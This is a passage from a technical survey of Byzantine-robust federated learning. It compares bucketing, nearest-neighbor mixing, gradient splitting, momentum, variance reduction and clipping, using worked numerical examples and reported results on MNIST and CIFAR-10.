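Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy for the failures they had found on sorted MNIST data. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It puts the n vectors it has received in random order.
2. It cuts the list into buckets of s vectors each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the bucket averages.

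Bucketing fixes the earlier example of 1,001 honest clients, where the median is −1 because 501 clients hold −1 and 500 hold +1. With buckets of two, about half of the pairs contain one −1 and one +1 and average 0. About a quarter average −1 and a quarter +1, so the median of the bucket averages is 0 in almost every round.

The paper's main lemma shows that bucketing brings honest inputs closer together but can increase the share of contaminated inputs. Suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². With buckets of s clients, the expected squared distance between the averages of two entirely honest buckets is at most ρ²/s, and each of these averages equals the honest average in expectation. But a single attacker can control its bucket's average. If every attacker lands in a different bucket, the contaminated share rises from δ = f/n to about sδ.

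For example, 25 clients in buckets of two form 12 pairs and one bucket with a single client. Five attackers make up 20% of the clients but can contaminate five of the 13 buckets, or 38%. This happens in about 63% of random groupings. In the rest, at least two attackers share a bucket, so fewer buckets are contaminated.

### Choosing the bucket size

Karimireddy and colleagues set the bucket size s to δ_max/δ, rounded down, where δ is the Byzantine share of clients and δ_max is the largest contaminated share the rule can handle. Their theorem requires δ_max to be below 1/4 for Krum and below 1/2 for the two medians. If 5% of clients are Byzantine, the server can use buckets of up to four for Krum and nine for the medians. At 20%, it can use buckets of two for the medians but only one for Krum, so Krum's inputs are not averaged.

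With this choice of s, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is at most of order δρ², which matches the lower bound. The bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor equal to the number of coordinates.

Krum's lower limit comes from a difficulty in the proof. The variance bound applies to a client fixed in advance, but Krum picks its client after comparing the vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the original analysis of Krum overlooked this, and their own proof avoids the problem only when the Byzantine share is below one quarter. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues later proved a guarantee for Krum at any share below one half. They also proved a guarantee for the coordinate-wise median without the additional factor.

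Bucketing does not always improve the guarantee, and in theory it helps most when attackers are rare. In the proof for the geometric median, the squared error is at most 4(g/(g − b))² times the variance of the clean buckets, where g buckets are clean and b are contaminated. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and no bucketing, this bound is 7.1 times the honest variance. Grouping the clients in pairs gives g = 8 and b = 5, which raises the factor to 28.4. The variance of the clean buckets halves, so the bound doubles to 14.2 times the honest variance. With one attacker among 100 clients, buckets of 20 reduce the bound from 4.1 to 0.36 times the honest variance.

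An earlier version of the method, called resampling, made s copies of each vector and distributed the sn copies among n buckets. An attacker could then contaminate up to s of the n buckets, so the trade-off was the same. In a test with 3 attackers among 24 clients, training converged at almost the same rate with either version. Bucketing takes less computation because the aggregation rule has fewer vectors to process. With 25 clients, for example, Krum compares 78 pairs of bucket averages instead of 300 pairs of client vectors.

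The server must also form new buckets in every round so that a rule that favors one bucket does not favor the same clients every time. Karimireddy and colleagues contrast this with a similar method by Yang and Li, designed for clients that report at different times, that reassigns clients only when a timer runs out. Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which clients Krum selected among 20, a few of which had flipped labels. Krum almost always selected an attacker without bucketing, but its choices were spread more evenly with larger buckets.

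### Bucketing on MNIST

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two MNIST tests with buckets of two. The table shows test accuracy on non-IID data in percent, and the change from the same rule without bucketing in percentage points:

| Rule with bucketing | No attackers, imbalanced digits | Change | Mimic attack, balanced digits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.74 | −0.01 | 92.67 | −0.06 |
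| Krum | 93.27 | +3.37 | 53.15 | +15.82 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.59 | +15.23 | 78.60 | +14.33 |
| Geometric median | 97.34 | +14.74 | 91.17 | +12.24 |
| Centered clipping | 98.75 | −0.03 | 92.56 | +1.03 |

Without attackers, the coordinate-wise median improved from 80.36% to 95.59%, so the model learned many of the rare digits it had missed before. Under the mimic attack, Krum improved from 37.33% to 53.15%. Bucketing separates the five copies from one another and from their original. On average, only 0.6 of the 12 pairs contain two of these six identical vectors, so Krum no longer finds a large cluster of identical vectors.

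Krum's accuracy remained poor, probably because it still selects a single bucket. Each step therefore uses data from at most two clients, and most clients in this test held only one or two digits. The theorem does not cover this case, because buckets of two exceed its limit for Krum when 20% of the clients are Byzantine. None of the robust rules clearly beat the plain average in either test, though neither test included an attack that seriously harms averaging.

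In other runs with 5 attackers among 25 clients, bucketing improved almost every rule under sign flipping, label flipping, mimic, inner-product manipulation and ALIE. With 53 clients and centered clipping, larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two were good enough and still worked when the attackers' share approached one quarter. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore recommend small buckets.

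### How nearest-neighbor mixing works

NNM, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, groups vectors by distance instead of at random:

1. For each client's vector, the server finds the n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

Suppose 50 honest clients send −1 and 50 send +1, so their average is 0. A single attacker that sends +1 gives +1 a majority, and Krum and both medians return +1. With NNM, the server first replaces each client's vector with the average of the 100 vectors nearest to it. A vector at −1 becomes the average of 50 values of −1 and 50 of +1, which is 0. A vector at +1 becomes the average of 51 values of +1 and 49 of −1, which is 0.02. All three rules then return 0.02, so NNM reduces the error by a factor of 50.

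NNM can also make the result worse. In the earlier example with five clients, the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, which average 4:

| Attacker's value | Values after mixing, attacker's last | Median without NNM | Median with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 4, 4, 4, 4, −23.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4, 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

An attacker at −100 is too far away to enter any honest client's average, so every honest value becomes exactly 4. An attacker at 0 is closer to 1, 2 and 3 than the honest 10 is, so it replaces the 10 in their averages. This reduces the variance of the honest values from 12.5 to 1.2, but it also moves their average from 4 to about 2.1.

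### Why mixing improves the robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, adding NNM gives a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

Let V be the variance of the honest vectors xᵢ, x̄ their average, and yᵢ the mixed vector of honest client i. The proof works as follows:

1. The n − f nearest neighbors of xᵢ and the n − f honest vectors are sets of equal size, drawn from only n vectors. At most f neighbors are therefore Byzantine, and at most f honest vectors are missing.
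2. The neighbors' total squared distance from xᵢ is no larger than that of the honest vectors, since the server picks the nearest ones. Replacing up to f vectors therefore has a limited effect: ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² is at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from xᵢ.
3. Averaged over all honest clients i, that mean squared distance is 2V. The mean of ‖yᵢ − x̄‖² is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) · V.
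4. This mean equals the variance of the mixed honest vectors plus the squared distance that their average has moved.
5. The rule's squared error in estimating the average of the mixed honest vectors is at most κ times their variance. Combining this error with the shift from step 4 gives at most κ + 1 times the sum in step 4.

In the example with the attacker at 0, the sum in step 4 is 1.2 + 3.5 = 4.7. The bound allows 25.

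If κ is of order 1, the new coefficient is of order f/n, which is the best possible order. The theorem holds for every set of vectors and involves no random grouping.

The next table gives the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for each rule, and what they imply for two systems:

| Rule | κ without NNM | 4 of 17 Byzantine: without, with NNM | 1 of 100 Byzantine: without, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
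| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 3.9, 11.9 | 0.062, 0.086 |
| Krum | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.7, 23.8 | 6.1, 0.57 |
| Either median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.3, 23.0 | 4.1, 0.41 |
| Smallest possible | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.010 |

With 4 attackers among 17 clients, NNM makes the guarantee almost three times worse for Krum and the medians. The factor 8f/(n − f) is 2.5 here, so the new bound must exceed the old one. The guarantee improves only if fewer than about 10% of clients are Byzantine, which means at most one attacker among 17. For the trimmed mean, the formula never gives an improvement, because that rule's coefficient is already of order f/n.

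All these values are upper bounds, so NNM may still reduce the actual error even when its guarantee gets worse. Allouah and colleagues found that NNM greatly improved the trimmed mean in experiments, and suggest that an average-case rather than worst-case analysis might explain this.

Neither method can reduce the error below the lower bound. In scenario A of the earlier ten-client example, two clients report 4, eight report 0, and the honest optimum is 1. NNM turns the two 4s into 1s and leaves the zeros unchanged, so the median is still 0. With buckets of two, at least three of the five bucket averages are 0, so the median is again 0.

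### A comparison under five attacks

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 4 attackers among 17 clients. They used a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1, which makes clients very different, and trained for 800 steps with momentum. The attacks were ALIE, inner-product manipulation, flipped labels, sign flipping and mimic. The table shows each method's worst accuracy over these attacks, in percent:

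| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

NNM had the highest worst-case accuracy for every rule, by at least 17 points. A plain average without attackers reached 98.03%, so the best defense still lost about 19 points. These figures somewhat overstate practical performance, because each is the highest accuracy at any point during training, averaged over five runs. A server under attack has no reliable way to find the best moment to stop.

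NNM was the best option for Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean under each of the five attacks. For the geometric median, it was best only under inner-product manipulation. Under ALIE, the geometric median alone reached 92.01%, compared with 81.26% with NNM and 39.83% with bucketing. Under sign flipping, bucketing reached 91.30% and NNM 86.33%. Bucketing was also ahead under flipped labels and mimic, but by at most two points, which is within the variation between runs.

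With bucketing, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean give identical results. Grouping 17 clients into pairs produces nine buckets, of which four may be contaminated, so the trimmed mean drops the four largest and four smallest values in each coordinate. This leaves only the median.

This setting is difficult for bucketing because up to 44% of its buckets are contaminated. For the geometric median, the earlier calculation gives a bound of about 50 times the honest variance with bucketing, 23 with NNM and 8.3 with neither. One could correctly predict from these bounds that bucketing could do harm here, but not that NNM would help.

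Bucketing looked much better in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, partly because the attacks were weaker. Those experiments used inner-product manipulation and ALIE at low, fixed strengths, while Allouah and colleagues optimized the strength of both attacks.

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-10, with 2 attackers among 17 clients and less extreme splits. Under ALIE with α = 1, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians with bucketing both ended near 10% accuracy, which is chance level, while NNM did far better. Even at α = 10, where clients are fairly similar, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10% and the geometric median barely reached 30%. Flipping labels did much less damage, and models learned well with either bucketing or NNM, though they converged faster with NNM.

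The bucket size probably contributed to these failures. Allouah and colleagues note that the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean were again exactly equivalent with bucketing. This implies buckets of at least three clients, because pairs would have given nine buckets, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would have averaged the middle five rather than taking the median. Up to two of the five or six buckets were therefore contaminated, compared with at most two of nine if the buckets had been pairs. The comparison does not show how the small buckets that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend would do against a few strong attackers.

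### Does random grouping weaken the guarantee?

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the differences between honest vectors only on average over random groupings. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 4 and 4, which have a variance of 4. They can be split into two pairs in three ways. In two of these, both pairs average 2 and the variance falls to zero. In the third, the pairs average 0 and 4, and the variance stays at 4. For any grouping and any bucket size, Allouah and colleagues can construct vectors for which bucketing achieves nothing, even without attackers. They argue that attackers have their best opportunity in rounds when bucketing fails to reduce the variance.

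However, the server chooses a new grouping each round, and only after it has received the vectors, so attackers cannot adapt their vectors to a bad grouping. The convergence theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues already accounts for bad rounds, because it bounds the expected squared gradient averaged over all rounds. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding guarantee for NNM also holds only in expectation when clients use random batches of data. They argue that clients could remove this randomness by computing full gradients, while the randomness of bucketing would remain.

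The objection is therefore stronger for a single training run than for the average over many runs. To measure the effect on CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues divided the aggregate's error by the standard deviation of the honest vectors at every step. Under ALIE and inner-product manipulation, this ratio was lower and steadier with NNM than with bucketing. But this experiment again had 2 attackers among 17 clients, so large buckets may explain part of the difference.

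### Cost and the number of attackers

NNM compares every pair of vectors, so it needs on the order of dn² operations for n vectors of length d. There are 136 pairs for 17 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Erbani and colleagues consider this too much computation for large-scale training. Allouah and colleagues point out that Krum needs the same order of computation and that faster approximate methods for finding neighbors exist. The coordinate-wise median needs only about dn operations, so adding NNM increases its computation by a much larger factor than Krum's.

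Recent papers mostly repeat the theoretical comparison. *ProDiGy* describes NNM as more effective than bucketing but says it needs more computation. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that bucketing clients in pairs can lower the share of attackers a rule tolerates from 50% to 25%. It also notes that NNM helps when attackers are few, which agrees with the limit of about 10% calculated above for an improved guarantee. The paper lists added computation as a drawback of both methods, although bucketing reduces the number of comparisons for a rule like Krum.

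NNM also needs a value for f, which a server rarely knows. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if a server assumes f̂ attackers when there are really f ≤ f̂, NNM gives a coefficient of at most 12f̂/(n − f) · (κ + 1), where κ is the coefficient of the underlying rule against f attackers. For the same κ, assuming ten attackers when there is only one therefore makes the bound ten times as large.

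Even without attackers, nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) can move the median further from the honest average. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the server assumes one of them is an attacker. NNM replaces each client's value with the average of the three values nearest to it, including its own. The results are 2, 2, 2 and 5, so the median is 2. Without NNM the median is 2.5, which is closer to the honest average of 4.

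### Gradient splitting

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose another way to adapt existing rules in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine clients and recorded which clients' gradients each rule used. MultiKrum and the geometric median, which are designed to use all honest gradients, included many more Byzantine ones when the data were non-IID. The coordinate-wise median excluded the Byzantine gradients but also ignored many honest ones, and its accuracy also fell.

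Liu and colleagues attribute the first failure to the large number of coordinates, which makes a malicious gradient hard to detect by its overall distance. They attribute the second to the loss of honest gradients that differ from the rest. Their method addresses both:

1. The server randomly divides the coordinates into p groups and splits every gradient accordingly.
2. In each group, it applies a robust rule to the clients' partial gradients and measures each client's distance from the result.
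3. It adds up each client's distances over all groups and averages the complete gradients of the n − f clients with the lowest totals.

The robust rule only provides a reference for judging clients, and the final result is an average of n − f complete gradients. So even when the rule is the median, the aggregate can use most clients' data.

Their error bound contains the factor 1 + (n − f + 1)/p, where p is the number of groups. For 5 attackers among 25 clients, this factor is 22 without splitting and 1.21 with 100 groups. Adding groups can bring the factor close to 1 but no lower, so some error remains, and it grows with the differences between honest clients. The bound also grows with the square of f/(n − f). Like the bound of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, it measures heterogeneity by the most unusual honest client instead of the average one.

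Liu and colleagues report that experiments on four image datasets support the method. The method has a weakness similar to NNM's. In the example with honest values 1, 2, 3 and 10 and an attacker at 0, the median is 2. The server discards the value farthest from the median, 10, and averages the other four to get 1.5, the same result as the median with NNM. With many coordinates, an attacker could also concentrate its changes in one group. If honest clients typically score 10 in each of 1,000 groups, a client that scores 200 in one group and 10 in the others has a total only about 2% above normal.

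FoundationFL instead adds synthetic updates before aggregation. Erbani and colleagues criticize its assumption that extreme values come from attackers. This assumption is unreliable when honest clients hold different data, particularly under the ALIE attack.

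## What do momentum, variance reduction and clipping remove, and what do they leave?

Bucketing, nearest-neighbor mixing and gradient splitting work on the vectors from a single round. Clients and servers can also use information from earlier rounds. This helps against sampling noise, which changes every round and averages out over time, but not against heterogeneity, because a client with unusual data has unusual gradients in every round.

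### Why noise can cause a permanent error

If all clients are honest and the server takes the plain average, sampling noise does no lasting harm. The errors average to zero, so with a small enough learning rate they cancel over many rounds. A robust rule can introduce a bias that does not cancel. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues consider honest values drawn from a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and median 1.26. The coordinate-wise median is therefore about 0.24 too low in every round, however many clients take part.

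Attackers can create a similar bias when the noise is symmetric. ALIE, for example, adds a small shift in the same direction every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an algorithm can't prevent this if shuffling the clients' vectors within each round leaves its output unchanged. On some strongly convex problem with identical data, such an algorithm ends with a loss at least of order (f/n)σ²/μ above the minimum. The result covers Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. It also covers centered clipping without momentum, since the previous aggregate doesn't identify which client sent which vector. For 1,000 rounds, the proof requires at least 32 attackers.

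When clients' data differ as well, Ruan and colleagues show that training without momentum ends with a squared honest gradient of at most order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

With very small batches, σ² may be much larger than G², so most of this floor can come from noise. Without momentum, the noise part is provably unavoidable for the worst aggregation rule with coefficient κ.

### Client momentum

With client momentum, each honest client keeps a running average mᵢ of its own gradients and sends that average instead of its latest gradient gᵢ:

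mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

With β = 0.9, momentum gives the latest gradient a weight of 10% and the two before it 9% and 8.1%. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging about 1/(1 − β) gradients, or ten here. The ten most recent gradients carry 65% of the weight. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls to 0.1² · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1/19 of its original value.

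This leaves much less room for ALIE. In the earlier example with 5 attackers among 25 clients, the honest average gradient was 0.1 and the honest standard deviation was 1. The attackers could send −0.15 and still be the median. What they can do after momentum depends on where the honest spread comes from:

| Source of the honest spread | Standard deviation with β = 0.9 | Attackers' value, which is also the median |
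|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise only | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Different data only | 1 | −0.15 |

If the spread is all noise, momentum gives the median the right sign. The attackers could keep sending −0.15, but only about three of the 20 honest values would lie below that, so the median would be an honest value. If the spread comes from differences in the clients' data, momentum doesn't change the result.

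Consider again two clients with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 11)², whose gradients differ by 10 at every model. Both clients average gradients from the same past models with the same weights, so the distance between their momentum vectors approaches 10. Because momentum starts from zero, the distance is 6.5 after ten rounds and 9.95 after fifty. With a larger β, the distance grows more slowly but still approaches 10.

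In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and identically distributed data, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum generally improved every rule they tested, especially against the ALIE and inner-product manipulation attacks. On sorted MNIST data, however, they report in their bucketing paper that momentum alone was not enough against the same two attacks.

### The convergence bound, term by term

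For training with momentum, the bucketing paper proves that the squared honest gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

cδG² + σ√(MD(cδ + 1/n)/T) + MD/T,

where cδ measures the rule's error, M is the largest curvature of the honest loss and D is its initial excess. The table splits the noise term in two and gives values for c = 1, δ = 0.1, n = 100, G² = 1, σ² = 100 and MD = 1, ignoring constants:

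| Term | Cause | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cδG² | attackers exploit heterogeneity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| σ√(MDcδ/T) | attackers exploit noise | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| σ√(MD/(nT)) | ordinary sampling noise | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| MD/T | the starting model was not optimal | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

After long training, heterogeneity accounts for most of the bound, even though the noise variance here is a hundred times G². If the share of attackers stays the same, adding clients shrinks only the ordinary sampling noise. Without attackers, the bound reduces to the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent.

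The noise terms vanish only if β moves closer to 1 in longer runs. In the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, the learning rate for a run of T rounds falls like 1/√T, and β rises with T. With the largest learning rate they allow, β = 1 − 1/√T, which is 0.99 for 10,000 rounds and 0.999 for a million. If a server keeps β at 0.9 and the learning rate constant, their bound still has a noise term, though a smaller one than without momentum.

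Their theorem also covers (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Momentum lowers the floor to order κG²/(1 − κB²), but the rate is still 1/√T in general. With or without momentum, the rate is 1/T if the squared gradient of the honest loss is at least proportional to the loss's excess over its minimum. Allouah and colleagues combined momentum with NNM in *Fixing by Mixing* and showed that the floor is then of order (f/n)G² in expectation, which is the best possible order.

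Ruan and colleagues also separated the two sources of error in an experiment. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 clients and four robust rules, and compared the results with momentum training that averaged only honest clients:

| Setting | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Very different clients (α = 0.1), batches of 64, no attack | clearly worse than the baseline | almost the same |
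| Similar clients (α = 10), batches of 1, no attack | much worse than the baseline | close to the baseline |
| Very different clients, batches of 1, with and without attacks | worst | better, but still short of the baseline |

The attacks were label flipping, sign flipping and ALIE, with four attackers. A test on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and batches of four showed the same pattern. Batches of one are an extreme case, and clients that can use larger batches have less noise for momentum to remove.

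The first row has a gap even though every client is honest. In the earlier five-client example, a robust rule had to return 0 for the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all five clients are honest, the true average is 0.2, so the rule's squared error is a quarter of the variance. This ratio equals f/(n − f), and Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that no robust rule can guarantee a smaller one.

### Variance reduction

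Momentum averages noise away slowly. Variance reduction instead makes clients send quantities that contain little noise to begin with. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, combine it with robust aggregation in a method called Byz-VR-MARINA:

1. The server sends the last aggregate g to all clients, together with the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with a small probability p.
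2. Every client takes the step θ_new = θ − γg.
3. On heads, each honest client sends its full gradient at θ_new.
4. On tails, each honest client draws a random batch and computes its gradient at both θ_new and θ. It sends the difference, and the server adds g to it.
5. The server applies a robust rule, and the result becomes the next g.

Clients may also compress the differences, for instance by sending only a few random coordinates.

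In a one-parameter regression with loss ½(aθ − y)² on a data point, the gradient is a²θ − ay. If θ moves from 2 to 2.1, the gradient on the same point changes by 0.1a², which does not depend on the target y. Clients send this change, which is 0.05 if a² is 0.5 and 0.15 if a² is 1.5. If θ moves by only 0.01, they send 0.005 or 0.015, so the noise shrinks with the step. The noise in the gradient itself does not shrink with the step, and it grows with θ, so no fixed σ² bounds it for all models. Byz-VR-MARINA does not need such a bound.

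After T rounds of Byz-VR-MARINA, the expected squared honest gradient is at most 2Φ/(γT) + 24cδG²/p, where Φ depends on the starting point. The first term falls like 1/T, compared with 1/√T for momentum. Halving the length of the gradient may therefore take 4 times as many rounds with Byz-VR-MARINA and 16 times as many with momentum, as long as the target stays above the floor set by the second term. *Learning from History* contains an intermediate method that adds a correction to momentum and reaches a rate of T^(−2/3) for identical data.

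The heterogeneity term remains, and its bound gets worse. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend setting p to the batch size divided by the number of records per client, so that the full gradients take no more computation on average than the batches. With batches of 32 and 3,200 records per client, p is 0.01, and the guaranteed floor is 100 times as high as with full gradients in every round. The guaranteed floor matches the lower bound only up to this factor of 1/p.

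The main Byz-VR-MARINA experiment tests the case where the floor is zero. Four honest clients and one attacker all held the same dataset, and the server used the coordinate-wise median with buckets of two. Of the methods compared, only Byz-VR-MARINA had an excess loss that fell exponentially.

### How many gradients are necessary?

Shi and Peng prove how many gradient computations any method needs if it uses a rule with coefficient κ and the rule may be the worst of its kind. In one query, every honest client computes one noisy gradient. For nonconvex losses with B = 0, bringing the length of the honest gradient within ε of its floor takes at least of order

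MDκσ²/ε⁴ + MDσ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + MD/ε²

queries. For κ = 0.1 and 90 honest clients, the noise terms have factors of 0.1 and 0.011. Most of the cost then comes from the rule's imprecision, and more clients don't reduce that part.

A simple case shows where the factor κσ² comes from. Suppose that all honest clients have the same loss, its gradient at the starting model is 2ε, and each client averages K noisy gradients before sending. The honest vectors then have a variance of about σ²/K. A rule with coefficient κ can have a squared error of κσ²/K, so if this is at least 4ε², the rule can return 0 every time and the model never moves. Preventing this requires K > κσ²/(4ε²), which is more than 100 gradients per client for κ = ⅓, σ² = 12 and ε = 0.1.

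A good rule may need fewer. Shi and Peng cite an older bound for the best possible rule, by Alistarh and colleagues. This bound is of order (f/n)²σ²/ε² when the losses are strongly convex, the clients hold identical data and the gradients are bounded.

Shi and Peng also develop methods that combine variance reduction with Nesterov's acceleration, which uses earlier steps to speed up gradient descent. They state that these methods match the lower bounds on both the final error and the number of queries, up to logarithmic factors. Their comparison of the bounds supports this for nonconvex losses, but for strongly convex losses the bounds in their preprint still differ by factors of the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With a condition number of 100, the guaranteed floor on the gradient's length is ten times the lower bound.

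### The radius of centered clipping

In centered clipping, a small radius τ limits what attackers can add, but a radius smaller than the spread of the honest vectors also shortens those vectors. The best radius is therefore about as large as that spread, which the server does not know.

Take the earlier honest values 1, 2, 3 and 10, which average 4, and repeat the clipping step until the result stops moving:

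| Radius τ | No attacker | One attacker at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | −8.5 |

With a small radius, the method returns the median and largely ignores how far away the honest value of 10 is, while a large radius gives the attacker more influence. A radius of 8 recovers the honest average when there is no attacker, but still leaves an error when an attacker is present.

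The right clipping radius also changes during training. As momentum reduces the noise in what clients send, the radius should shrink too, but only down to the spread caused by differences in their data. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing paper set the radius to τ = 10/(1 − β) against every attack and left choosing it automatically as an open problem. The clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues, described earlier, later addressed this problem.

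The published guarantees for clipping are weak. In *Learning from History*, the squared error after l clipping steps is at most 3(9.7δ)^l times the initial squared error, plus 4,000δρ², where δ is the fraction of attackers and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The first term roughly halves with each step when 5% of clients are attackers, but shrinks by only 3% when 10% are, and the second term is then 400ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants. Shi and Peng derive a coefficient of 18√2 · (f/n) · √(n − f), which is about 24 when f = 10 of n = 100 clients are attackers, compared with 0.84 for the trimmed mean.

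In practice, centered clipping often beats the trimmed mean, and the radius may matter less than the theory suggests. On CIFAR-10, Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three or five clipping steps, and accuracy hardly changed. However, the clients in that test had identically distributed data, so the result does not show how sensitive the method is to the radius when an honest client is far from the rest.

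### Clipping before aggregation

A server can also clip long gradients, which means shortening them to a set limit, before it applies another rule such as the median. With a fixed limit of 5, an attacker's gradient of length 100 shrinks to 5, but an honest client's gradient of length 10 also loses half its length. A sign-flipped gradient of length 4 passes unchanged. As honest gradients shrink during training, the same limit becomes too loose.

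Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that a fixed clipping limit improves robustness against some attacks but is useless or harmful against others. They propose Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which adjusts the limit and preserves the theoretical guarantee of the aggregation rule applied after it. ARC consistently improved robustness in their image classification experiments, and helped most when clients' data differed greatly and attacks were severe.

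ARC also provably lowers the final error bound if training starts from a good model. This is consistent with the general lower bounds, which assume nothing about the starting model. Evidence that the starting model is close to the honest optimum, such as earlier training on trusted data, can rule out some of the scenarios in those proofs.

### Sampling clients

Most of these results assume that all clients take part in every round. A server with many clients usually contacts only a random sample, and the sample can contain a much larger share of attackers than the whole group. For 100 clients, the chances are as follows:

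| Attackers among 100 | Clients sampled | Chance that at least half the sample is Byzantine | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.067% | 49% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.065% | 48% |

One such round can ruin the model, because a Byzantine majority can make the median return any value. Larger samples reduce this risk quickly, but heterogeneity increases it because it may lower the breakdown point well below one half. If the breakdown point were one quarter, as it is for B² = 2, three attackers in a sample of ten would exceed it. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, 6% of rounds would include at least three. However, a single round above the breakdown point need not cause failure, because the breakdown theorem concerns a fixed group of clients throughout training.

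Sampling also weakens momentum. If the server contacts 10 of 100 clients per round, each client takes part about once every ten rounds. Its last ten gradients then span about 100 rounds, so many of them come from outdated models.

Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proves that a version of Byz-VR-MARINA can be robust with partial participation if it clips gradient differences. Differences are easier to clip than gradients because the server can bound the honest ones. If a client's loss has curvature at most L_max, its gradient changes by at most L_max times the distance the model has moved, which the server knows. The server can therefore choose a clipping radius that leaves honest differences intact and still limits the damage from a round in which most sampled clients are Byzantine. Clipping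 differences does not remove the heterogeneity floor, because the clients' full gradients still differ with their data.

### Local steps

When clients take several gradient steps before reporting, their updates contain less noise relative to their size. Suppose a client has loss ½(θ − c)² and a learning rate of 0.1. One step moves its model 10% of the way to c, and ten steps move it 65% of the way. If every gradient has independent noise with the same variance, the ratio of noise variance to squared movement after ten steps is 11% of the ratio after one step. Ten local steps therefore reduce relative noise about as much as averaging nine gradients. The disagreement between clients with different values of c grows in proportion to the updates, so its relative size stays the same.

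If the clients' losses also have different curvatures, local steps create an error of their own, even with no attacker and a plain average. For example, if one client has loss ½θ² and another has (3/2)(θ − 4)², the honest optimum is 3. Averaging the clients' models leads to 3 with one local step per round, about 2.4 with ten, and 2 if each client trains to its own optimum.

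## Which honest clients lose influence when a server defends itself?

Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 5. The plain average is 1. A server that uses the trimmed mean must first decide how many attackers to allow for:

| Attackers assumed | Values dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | one 0 and one 5 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 2 | two 0s and both 5s | 0 |

The right answer is 0 if the two clients are attackers and 1 if they are honest. In the second case, the server has removed everything they contributed. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so whether these clients have any influence depends on what the server assumes.

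### The cost of assuming too many attackers

Assuming too few attackers is dangerous. If the two clients are attackers and send 5,000 instead of 5, a server that assumed one attacker gets 625. Let f̂ again be the number of attackers the server assumes and f the true number. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that when f̂ < f, a rule that tolerates f̂ attackers can have unlimited error, and training can diverge.

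Assuming too many has a cost as well. The paper proves that a rule designed for f̂ ≥ f attackers has a robustness coefficient of at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

For the ten clients, as in the earlier example with eight 0s and two 4s, a rule that allows for two attackers and has a finite coefficient must return 0. If all ten clients are honest, the squared error is 1 and the variance is 4. The ratio is 1/4, which equals 2/(10 − 0 − 2). For a server that allows for four attackers, the bound is 4/6. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) had already shown that when there are no attackers, the worst-case error grows with the number of attackers a rule tolerates.

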